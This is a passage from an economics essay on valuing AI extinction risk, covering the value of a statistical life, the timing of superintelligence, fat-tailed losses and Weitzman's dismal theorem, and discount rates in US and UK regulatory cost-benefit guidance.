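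A harder problem is that the VSL and the curvature of utility ought to fit together, and the evidence suggests that they do not. From the formula for the VSL, Lashkari derives how it should change with income:

percentage rise in VSL for each 1% rise in consumption = curvature + 1 / v(c)

With v(c) at six and a curvature of 2, the VSL should rise by about 2.2% for each 1% rise in consumption. The studies Jones cites find a rise of only 0.5% to 1%, which implies a curvature of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. At such values, welfare has no upper limit, and in Jones's model, very large risks are worth taking for enough growth. Growiec and Prettner, however, cite other research that mostly puts the curvature above 1. Jones's cautious result at a curvature of 2 is therefore less certain than it appears in his tables. This uncertainty matters more for whether to build a dangerous AI at all than for whether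 to wait a year, since waiting is better even under log utility if mortality stays the same.

The same relationship gives people in poor countries a lower VSL. If VSL rises in proportion to income, someone with a tenth of the average American's income has a VSL of $1 million. Applying that value to all 8 billion people makes a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk worth $80 trillion, while applying the American value makes it worth $800 trillion. An international body would have to decide whether to value lives by what people can afford, which counts a poor person's death as a smaller loss, or to use one figure for everyone. The US government can avoid this choice by counting only Americans, but that leaves out 96% of the people at risk.

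Government budgets imply a much lower figure than wages do. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, the percentage point in the worked case is worth $2.6 trillion to Americans, less than the $3.1 trillion cost of the delay, so the government should let the lab release. Gans does not give the calculation. A small asteroid budget is also weak evidence of what people think their lives are worth, because it may mean that politicians neglect rare disasters or that more money would achieve little.

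### Lives lost by waiting

The social sum so far omits the people who would die during the year of waiting and whom the new system might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for speed because of these deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

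Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it then increases life expectancy if the chance of disaster x satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 97%. Critics replied that this would sacrifice 97% of humanity for the benefit of the other 3%. The condition only compares launching now with never launching, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety improves in the meantime. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 5% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies no delay at all. If it halves each year, the best delay is 6.8 months. A 20% risk justifies about eight months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second.

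In the worked case, the risk starts at 5% and falls to 4% after a year. In Bostrom's model, releasing now is the better choice because it gives each person 1,330 more years on average, compared with 1,312 after a year's wait. But the model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, which must be 2.5% for people to have an average of 40 years left. That amounts to 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people die late in life. With the real figure of 62 million, the average after a year's wait rises to 1,335 years, and waiting becomes the better choice.

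Waiting prevents an average of 80 million deaths from extinction but allows up to 62 million from other causes, so the margin in its favor is small. The margin is even smaller in dollars. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a release immediately prevented all of these deaths, and each was valued at $10 million, the delay would cost $30 trillion in lives and $3.1 trillion in lost output, almost as much as the $34 trillion gain from waiting.

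No medicine could spread that fast, however. Bostrom himself says, about AI just short of superintelligence, that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If the system prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, the cost would be $3 trillion. Also, most people who die are old. At $250,000 per year of life, someone with ten years left would be valued at $2.5 million, unless the new medicine would make them young again.

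Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of later generations for another paper. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### People who do not yet exist

Counting later generations raises the value of safety further. If a year of life is worth $250,000, a year of welfare for the American population is worth $85 trillion. The table combines this figure with the earlier values of the whole future, which were 67, 200 and 1,000 years of today's welfare.

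| Who counts | Value of one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Americans now alive | $34 trillion |
| All future years, marked down by 1.5% a year (Nordhaus) | $57 trillion |
| All future years, marked down by 0.5% (median expert) | $170 trillion |
| All future years, marked down by 0.1% (Stern) | $850 trillion |

Even on the first line, the government prefers to wait. Shulman and Thornley (2023) make this point about catastrophes in general in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue that governments should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley agree, but think that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no weight on future generations, is enough to support that conclusion.

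They also think the longtermist argument would justify too much. At Stern's rate, removing less than 0.004 percentage points of risk would justify the whole $3.1 trillion cost of the delay. A democratic government could not impose such costs on its voters for so small a reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley would let the government add only what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for their descendants. Some longtermists reply that many moral traditions regard the end of humanity as worse than the sum of the individual deaths, so voters might accept higher costs. Jones concedes a similar point about his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

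Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones lowers his discount rate so that later generations count for much more, and considers an AI that makes consumption unlimited. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if mortality stays the same. If AI also halves mortality, it rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives benefit every later generation and make the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk is 50%.

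Counting future generations matters most when evaluating measures that do little for people alive today. A sealed refuge that could keep a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe would add almost nothing to the average American's chance of survival, so it would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it might allow humanity to recover, and only a government that gave some weight to the people born afterwards would build it.

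## Fat tails and the limits of expected loss

The worked case calculates the public's expected loss by multiplying a probability of extinction by a value for the lives lost. Climate economists found that this method can fail when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome is or how likely it is. In 2009 Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such a risk has no upper limit, whatever discount rate society uses. His result does not apply directly to AI. If it did, no benefit could justify releasing the system in the worked case. But some of his reasoning does apply, and it reveals another difference between what a firm and a society count as a loss.

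### Thin and fat tails

A distribution has a thin tail if probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail they fall more slowly, typically as a power of the outcome:

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^a

Here X is the size of a loss, m is the smallest loss considered and a is the tail exponent. Each doubling of the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^a, however large the loss already is, so a lower exponent means a fatter tail.

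Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He fits both to the same two estimates, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (normal distribution) | Fat tail (power law) |
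|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves agree at 3°C and 4.5°C, but at 10°C the fat-tailed probability is 20,000 times the thin-tailed one. Someone who worries that 10°C might end civilisation has to choose between the two curves with almost no data.

### The dismal theorem

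The economy in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, and an extra unit of it brings C^(−η) of welfare, as in the Ramsey rule. To give people in the future one more unit for certain, people today should be willing to give up

β · E[C^(−η)]

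where β is the weight that pure time preference leaves on future welfare. The result depends on how likely very low values of C are.

Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that Y falls by the same amount each time consumption halves. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the average is finite. The Ramsey rule then gains one term:

r = ρ + ημ − ½η²s²

Uncertainty lowers the discount rate, but only by a fixed amount.

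Nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, which Weitzman loosely compares to the findings of n scientific studies. He starts from a prior belief that favours no particular scale, with the probability of s proportional to s^(−k). The forecast for Y is then an average over many normal distributions, some of them very wide, and the wide ones account for nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes. However many observations people collect, they cannot completely rule out a wide distribution. The forecast therefore has a fat tail, whose density falls only in inverse proportion to the distance from the centre raised to the power n + k.

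The table shows how this affects the average when curvature is 2 and n + k is 10, with the likelihood of one halving of consumption set to 1.

| Times consumption halves | Consumption left | Welfare from an extra unit | Relative likelihood | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 256 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00024 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 16,384 | 1 in 280 million | 0.00006 |
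| 10 | 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.0000001% | 1.15 quintillion | 1 in 590 trillion | 1,950 |

The product shrinks at first, but after the seventh halving it grows without limit, so the average is infinite. More data delay this growth, but the average remains infinite. If n + k is 100, the product starts to grow after the 72nd halving.

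Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It holds for any positive curvature and any discount rate, and he concluded that the dispute over discounting might matter less than the dispute over how bad a climate disaster could be.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not think that society should pay an infinite sum. After 30 halvings, someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would have a small fraction of a cent, and would have died long before reaching that level. He therefore adds a floor, D, below which people die and their welfare is zero. The floor depends on λ, the value of survival as a multiple of consumption. If the curvature is 2,

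D = 1 / (1 + λ)

and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of falling below the floor is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Value of survival (λ) | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman takes λ to be roughly 100 for an individual life and thinks it should be much higher for civilisation. The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody can measure. For any given λ, avoiding a disaster far enough in the future is worth almost nothing today. But avoiding the same disaster is worth nearly everything people have if λ is large enough for the given discount rate.

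The figure of 100 is the ratio of the value of a whole life to one year's consumption, so the 33% makes most sense as a one-off payment out of one year's income. Jones's figure of six is the ratio of the value of life to consumption over the same period. With λ at six, removing the 0.5% risk is worth 2.9% of all future consumption.

### Nordhaus on the conditions and the asteroid

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thinks that it needs unusually strong assumptions. He illustrates them with building codes for earthquakes. In his example, a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. It then considers the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years and so on. The recommended distance usually levels off, because the rarer earthquakes are not destructive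 enough to change it much, but it would keep growing forever if the theorem applied.

A fat tail alone does not produce this result. If 1/C, which measures how poor people become, has a tail exponent of *a*, the average in Weitzman's model is finite whenever *a* is greater than the curvature of utility. Under Weitzman's forecast, the average is infinite at any curvature, because the probabilities fall with the number of times C halves, and this decline is slower than any inverse power of 1/C.

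To estimate how fat real tails are, Nordhaus collected output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured the change over each ten-year period. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. The tail exponent was 4.2 for all declines of at least 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He took 3 as a representative value and concluded that the theorem would require a curvature of at least 4. But he put the exponent for cumulative probabilities into a formula that needs the exponent for the density, which is one lower, so the correct threshold is 3.

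This still leaves a curvature of 2 below the threshold, but by a small margin. For the worst disasters the threshold is 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that Nordhaus considers too small. The data also come from countries that could trade with neighbours or receive aid from them, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once.

His asteroid example is more persuasive. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the Earth, and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. If welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, we should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, which nobody would do. If we instead put a finite value on survival, the decision depends on the probability. At $1 million for each of the 8 billion lives, deflecting the asteroid is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 1 in 800. At the American figure of $10 million,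 the threshold is 1 in 8,000.

### Which objections succeed

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews the criticisms and finds that only those of the utility function are valid.

Some economists had objected that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. Weitzman's infinite price is for a tiny amount of consumption that reaches the future with certainty. Once people have sent a little ahead, the future can no longer fall to zero, so they would not want to send everything. Millner accepts the algebra but doubts that any climate policy can guarantee such a transfer. Cutting emissions may only make extreme warming less likely, and the expected loss can then remain infinite under every policy. In his model the density of warming T falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ), so expected welfare is finite only if

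g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If g and γ are both 2, values he bases on published climate models, the curvature has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's higher estimate of γ, 6.7, it has to be below 1.15.

Other critics deny that the tail is fat. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, would give Weitzman's forecast a thin tail. Physics may also limit the warming, and Nordhaus uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by at most about 12°C. Millner replies that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. The usual climate models leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would fall to zero at some lower temperature, and there is any chance of reaching that temperature, the expected loss is again infinite.

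That leaves the utility function, which Millner replaces with

U = ζ · (ν + c/η)^(1−η)

where ζ is a constant that sets the scale. A positive ν keeps welfare finite when consumption is zero. In an example with a very fat tail and η at 4, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the price of a sure unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the exact choice of ν matters much less. A limit on how bad things can get also has a useful consequence for policy: sufficiently unlikely events can no longer change which of two policies is better.

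The economist Robert Pindyck, whose calculations Millner summarises, limited marginal utility instead and found that people may even prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one. Weitzman's figures help explain why. If greenhouse gases reach 700 parts per million, his thin-tailed curve gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming and his fat-tailed curve gives 25%. For at least 10°C, the chances are 0.1% and 3.2%. Someone who thinks all warming above 5°C is equally disastrous should therefore prefer the fat-tailed risk.

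A limit on each person's loss does not guarantee a limit on society's. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's welfare is bounded but some people are far more averse to risk than others. The total can still be infinite because a tiny minority of extremely cautious people dominates it. This result requires a population with no upper limit on risk aversion, which is hard to believe, but it shows that a typical person's preferences may be a poor guide to society's.

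In 2011, Weitzman replied to his critics that infinity was a "side show". He argued that anyone can remove it by choosing a floor or a bounded utility function, but that the answer then depends on that choice. The hundred-million-fold range in Millner's example supports this argument for low values of ν. Weitzman went further in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), where he called the infinite price "an absurd result" but kept it as a "cautionary tale" against leaving out extreme outcomes just because their probabilities are small.

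### Extinction is a single outcome

In Weitzman's model, people can always become poorer, and the poorer they are, the more valuable an extra unit of consumption becomes. Extinction, by contrast, either happens or doesn't, so we need only its probability and a value for the loss, and the shape of the tail is irrelevant.

If we treat extinction as zero consumption, the expected loss can still be infinite without a fat tail. Millner points out that any chance of zero consumption is enough if the curvature is 1 or more. But then we could not rank the two options in the worked case. Releasing now carries a 5% chance of an infinite loss and waiting carries a 4% chance, so the expected loss is infinite either way.

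The first section's expression for welfare counts extinction as the absence of people, which makes more sense than counting it as people with zero consumption. The loss is then the welfare people would otherwise have had, which is finite as long as the discount rate on welfare stays above zero. Millner makes a similar argument about climate disasters. He would subtract the minimum level that makes a life worth adding from average welfare, then multiply the result by the number of people alive. A disaster that leaves few survivors is then much less able to dominate the total.

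This reasoning assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention. If people survived in conditions worse than death, the loss could exceed the value of their lives, and a floor of zero would understate the loss.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen threats that might be as serious as climate change, but he thought climate change more worrying. He compared climate change in detail with two other threats, genetically modified crops and asteroid strikes. Evolution has already tested countless genetic mutations, which is some reassurance about modified crops, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. We have neither kind of evidence for a new AI system. Judged by how much we know from theory and experience, which was Weitzman's own criterion, AI belongs in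 the same category as climate change.

### Not knowing the probability

Uncertainty about the probability of extinction cannot create an unbounded tail, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For a single decision, only the average probability matters. If the extinction risk from a release is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, the expected loss is the same as for a known risk of 5%.

But the average estimate can be much higher than the typical one. In the survey of AI researchers that Kauk reported, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If every answer deserves equal weight, a government should use the mean. If a year of safety work still removes a fifth of the risk, as in the worked case, waiting a year would then cut the risk by 3.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $110 trillion to Americans, instead of $34 trillion at the median. At a discount rate of 12%, the owners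 would still be $61 billion better off releasing now.

Nordhaus objects to a similar use of averages in climate science. Weitzman averaged the extreme estimates of 22 studies, but if the studies rest on partly independent data, combining the data gives a narrower range. This objection is weaker for AI, because researchers who guess at the chance of extinction have read the same arguments and have no separate data to combine. A better reason to distrust the 16.2% figure is that it depends heavily on a minority of very high answers.

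### What a cap does to a fat tail

Fat tails may describe the losses from AI accidents that most people survive. Suppose these accidents each cause a loss of at least $1 billion, and the losses have a tail exponent of 0.8. We have to assume the exponent because there are too few large AI accidents to estimate it. With an exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite if losses have no upper limit.

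In practice, everyone has a limit. A firm worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, because of limited liability. American society can lose about $3,400 trillion, if we value 340 million lives at $10 million each. That would be a misleading price for certain death, but here the chance that an accident is so large is only about 6 in a million. With a limit of K, the expected loss from an accident is

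m · [1 + ((K/m)^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)]

For the firm this comes to $16 billion, and for society to $97 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents.

| Tail exponent | Share of accidents that cost over $1 trillion | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Society's loss divided by the firm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | $62 billion | $3.7 trillion | 59 |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | $16 billion | $97 billion | 6.1 |
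| 1 | 0.1% | $7.9 billion | $16 billion | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 1.02 |

At an exponent of 1.5, limited liability hardly matters, because very large losses are too rare to add much. At 0.8, about 84% of society's expected loss is damage beyond the first $1 trillion, and limited liability leaves all of it out of the firm's expected loss. The discount rate does not affect this difference, because the firm and society count the same accident at the same time.

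The cap can also lead a firm to favor fewer accidents when limiting their severity would be better for society. Suppose a redesign would make accidents twice as common but ensure that none costs more than $100 billion. It would cut society's expected loss from $97 billion to $17.1 billion, but the firm would keep the original design because its own expected loss would rise from $15.9 billion to $17.1 billion.

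Society's limit is as uncertain as Weitzman's floor, but it has less effect on the expected loss. Counting future generations at Stern's rate of pure time preference makes the limit 25 times as high but only doubles the expected loss, to $189 billion.

All these sums are small beside the extinction risk in the worked case. It would take about 350 such accidents to match the $34 trillion value of a single percentage point of that risk. For anyone who accepts the 5%, smaller disasters barely affect the decision. They matter more for systems that could cause a great deal of damage but are very unlikely to kill everyone.

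### Estimating losses that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate the tail of a loss distribution from past claims. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for AI, where many possible disasters have never happened and some have not been thought of. The paper bases its method on an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One exercise describes a car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium.

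For AI, one group would write equally detailed stories, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the results and commission the next story. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

The expected yearly loss from each type of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. For example, a type of disaster with a 2% chance each year and an average cost of $50 billion adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst with only a 30% chance of thinking of it will count $300 million on average. Carpenter and colleagues show that analysts who rely on past events consistently underestimate the total in this way. They also expect the exercise to restrain exaggerated fears, because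 underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability once they see its details.

The method assumes that the average loss is finite, so it has trouble with very fat tails. With an exponent of 0.8, the average is finite only if losses have a limit, and even then a moderate number of scenarios can be misleading. If we drew 100 accidents at random from the distribution in the example, there would be a 67% chance that none cost more than $1 trillion, and the average would then miss most of society's expected loss. Weitzman warned of the same problem in computer simulations of climate change and recommended deliberately including far more of the worst cases. Story writers can do this easily, but the underwriters' probabilities for those cases will remain guesses, because no real event will happen in time to correct them.

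### The good tail

The profits from AI may have a fat tail too. Suppose the $1 trillion in the worked case is an average over possible successes, with a tail exponent of 1.5. The median success is then worth about $530 billion, and the best 1% of successes contribute more than a fifth of the average. Investors who own many companies care mainly about the average, so they give these rare successes full weight. Limited liability also limits their losses but not their gains, which makes a riskier strategy more attractive to them.

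Society gains less from these successes. In Jones's model, welfare has a ceiling when the curvature of utility is 2, so a fat tail of wealth gains does little to offset a risk of death unless AI also lengthens lives.

### Several catastrophes at once

A society that faces several threats cannot judge each one separately and add up the results. With λ at 1,000, removing a 0.5% risk is worth 83% of consumption. Removing six independent risks of that size is worth 97%, because people cannot give up more than they consume.

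Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Jones's utility function gives a simple example. Welfare is the chance of survival multiplied by 7 − 1/c, where c is the share of consumption left. Suppose there are four independent threats, each with a 5% chance of killing everyone, and removing any one of them costs 20% of today's consumption every year. If only one threat existed, it would be worth giving up as much as 23% of consumption to remove it, so the project would pass. The table shows what happens when all four exist.

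| Threats removed | Chance of survival | Consumption left | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 100% | 4.89 |
| 1 | 86% | 80% | 4.93 |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 4.81 |
| 3 | 95% | 40% | 4.28 |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 2.00 |

Society should remove one threat and live with the other three. Each project makes people poorer, so the next one costs them more welfare.

The problem is serious only when the projects are expensive. In the worked case, a year's delay costs 10% of one year's output, or 0.25% of output over 40 years, so a government can judge the delay almost as if no other threat existed. If the government wanted to spend a fifth of national income on AI safety indefinitely, it would first have to ask what else could kill its citizens and how much preventing those threats would cost.

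## Putting the risk into a regulatory cost-benefit analysis

American agencies estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation before they issue it, and officials in Britain and the European Union do much the same. They could apply the same analysis to a rule that makes AI labs wait. The calculation would take about a page, and the discount rate would matter less than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. The analysis would be weakest in its evidence that the rule would reduce the risk at all.

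### A year's wait, step by step

To assess a one-year ban on any lab releasing a system like the one in the worked case, the agency first needs a baseline, a forecast of what happens without the ban. If the lab's owners discount at 12%, they release now, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If they had already decided to wait, the ban would change nothing, and the agency could count neither benefits nor costs.

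The next step is to estimate the rule's effect on the risk. If the rule binds every lab, the risk falls to 4%. If it doesn't cover a foreign rival that has a 50% chance of releasing a similar system immediately, the risk falls only to 4.5%. The public's cost also halves, because the rival's customers would get the benefits of its system without delay.

The agency then converts both sides into dollars. If the rule binds everyone, the country loses $3.1 trillion of output. At $10 million a life, the expected loss from extinction is $170 trillion now without the rule, or $136 trillion a year later with it. Discounted at 2%, the later loss is worth $133 trillion today, so the rule reduces the expected loss by $37 trillion. At 7%, the reduction is $43 trillion, so the higher rate again favours waiting.

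None of these inputs is certain, so the agency has to vary them. If the risks were a tenth as large (0.5% now and 0.4% in a year), the gain at 2% would be $3.7 trillion, barely more than the lost output. Finally, the agency should compare the rule with other rules as well as with doing nothing, because a one-year wait may pass the test even though a wait of six months or two years would do more good.

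### The official discount rates

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews regulations for the president, sets out the method in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies calculate costs and benefits twice, using discount rates of 3% and 7%. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes the lower rate as the "social rate of time preference" and the higher one as the average pre-tax return on private capital. Using both rates does not settle the argument over what else the money could earn. OMB also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower, positive rate when a rule affects later generations.

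In November 2023, OMB replaced the two rates with a default of 2%. It had proposed 1.7% in April, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB's peer reviewers disagreed about the revision. In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, one of them recalls that most thought basic parts of it were ill-advised, including the changes to the discount rate. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, another reviewer, Cordes (2026), supported the revision with some caveats.

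The new version of Circular A-4 had little time to affect rules. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) explains. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The order returned agencies to discount rates of 3% and 7%, though EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions a legal objection to it under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. OMB (2026) published newer rates in March of that year, but they apply to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, not to regulation.

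The British Treasury derives its discount rate from the Ramsey rule. Its *Discounting* (February 2026) adds 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk to get 3.5%. Effects on life and health get a rate of 1.5%, which leaves out the growth term. For effects more than 50 years away, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, a requirement the Treasury justified by citing Stern.

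Officials who appraise an AI rule should leave the 1% allowance for catastrophic risk out of the discount rate, because the Treasury meant it to cover disruptions unconnected with the project. The same applies to Stern's allowance for extinction, because the discount rate should not include a danger that the rule might prevent.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that this 1% mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They recommended a standard rate of 3%, which adds 1% to a risk-free rate of 2% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. Their version of the Ramsey rule gave a risk-free rate of 1.875%, while inflation-linked British government bonds yielded slightly over 2%. The ethical and market approaches, over which Stern and Nordhaus had disagreed, now gave almost the same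 risk-free rate.

The government adopted the 3% headline rate in its autumn Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full, according to the University of York (2026). The change affects regulation as well as public spending because HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026, also covers regulatory impact assessments. The 2023 edition of the European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* also recommended 3%.

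| Guidance | Main rate | Effects in the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, reinstated in 2025 | 3% and 7% | Agencies may add a lower rate |
| US, 2023 version, revoked in 2025 | 2% | Rate declines over time |
| UK, February 2026 | 3.5%, or 1.5% for life and health | 2.5% and 1.07% after 75 years |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendations | 3%, or 1.5% for social insurance | 2.25% and 0.75% after 75 years |

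Freeman and Groom use "social insurance" to mean projects whose benefits are largest in a national disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic. The social insurance argument for the 1.5% rate fits AI rules that help people whom a disaster has made poor, such as a rule that limits the damage from an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. It does not fit rules that prevent extinction, because the people who benefit have escaped the disaster and may be richer than ever. The better reason for a low rate in their case is that survival does not lose value as incomes grow.

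Freeman and Groom would drop the standard discount rates for effects more than 125 years away and require officials to analyse people's welfare explicitly. They think that over such long periods, small errors in the rate change the results too much.

### What governments have counted so far

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. It put no monetary value on a catastrophe. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" during later negotiations, so the assessment did not cover them.

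California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. State legislatures can pass such laws without the analysis that Circular A-4 requires of federal agencies. The thresholds determine which dangers a company must deal with, but they don't put a monetary value on the harm, so the death of everyone meets California's definition in the same way as the death of 51 people.

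### A break-even test

An agency that cannot estimate a benefit can work out how large it would have to be. OMB's 2003 circular recommends this "break-even" analysis for effects that agencies cannot quantify. Consider a rule that costs $10 billion a year for ten years and lowers the chance of extinction in the tenth. It pays for itself if the reduction in risk is at least

x = $10 billion × [((1 + r)^10 − 1) / r] / $3,400 trillion

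The numerator is what the ten payments would have grown to by year ten at discount rate r. The denominator is the earlier figure for 340 million American lives, which is valid only for small changes in risk.

| Discount rate | Present value of the costs | Present value of the lives | Smallest reduction in risk that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (UK review, social insurance) | $92 billion | $2,930 trillion | 1 in 32,000 |
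| 2% (US, 2023) | $90 billion | $2,789 trillion | 1 in 31,000 |
| 3% (US, 2003, and UK) | $85 billion | $2,530 trillion | 1 in 30,000 |
| 7% (US, 2003) | $70 billion | $1,728 trillion | 1 in 25,000 |
| 12% (the lab's owners) | $57 billion | $1,095 trillion | 1 in 19,000 |

At 2%, each American pays $29 a year for ten years, and their chance of dying in the disaster falls by 1 in 31,000. Across the population, that saves about 11,000 lives on average.

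Raising the rate from 2% to 7% makes the test only about a quarter harder to pass, because a higher rate shrinks both the costs and the benefit. Even a regulator who used the lab owners' discount rate would often reach the same verdict. But if the same ten years of spending prevented a disaster a century from now, the thresholds would be 1 in 5,200 at 2% and 1 in 56 at 7%.

For a danger that may arrive within a decade, a rule's chance of working affects the result far more than the discount rate does. Suppose a rule would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point if it worked and do nothing otherwise. For its expected benefits to cover its costs, it would need a 3.2% chance of working at a 2% discount rate, or a 4.1% chance at 7%. Reasonable people could put that chance anywhere from almost zero to more than half. A rule that requires audits, for instance, helps only if the auditors notice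 the danger, somebody acts on their report and the remedy succeeds. If those chances are 20%, 50% and 30%, the rule has a 3% chance of working, and its expected benefits fall just short of its costs even at the 2% rate.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. An agency could still learn something from intermediate results, such as how often auditors find dangerous behaviour that researchers have planted in a test model. Such results would be evidence for one step between safety research and a lower hazard, but not for all of them.

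### Tiny probabilities, side effects and lost benefits

Someone who accepts a 5% risk of extinction should support the $10 billion rule at a 2% discount rate if it has at least a 1 in 1,550 chance of preventing the disaster. Supporters of almost any proposal could claim a chance that high. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that Pascal thinks almost impossible.

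One reply is that the probabilities here are not especially small, since governments already spend money on road safety and clean air to reduce individual risks of this size. But traffic engineers can count crashes before and after they change a junction, and an AI regulator has no such record. Without evidence, a claim that a rule lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 31,000 deserves no more weight than a claim that the rule raises it by that amount.

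A second check is to add up the claimed risk reductions. If the total risk is 5%, at most 1,550 rules can each remove a 1-in-31,000 risk. Together they would cost $15.5 trillion a year, half of American GDP. As with several separate threats, each rule might pass its own test even if nobody could afford them all, so a government would have to start with the most effective. This check doesn't justify a proposal whose effect is pure guesswork, but it does prevent a large number of such proposals from using up the budget.

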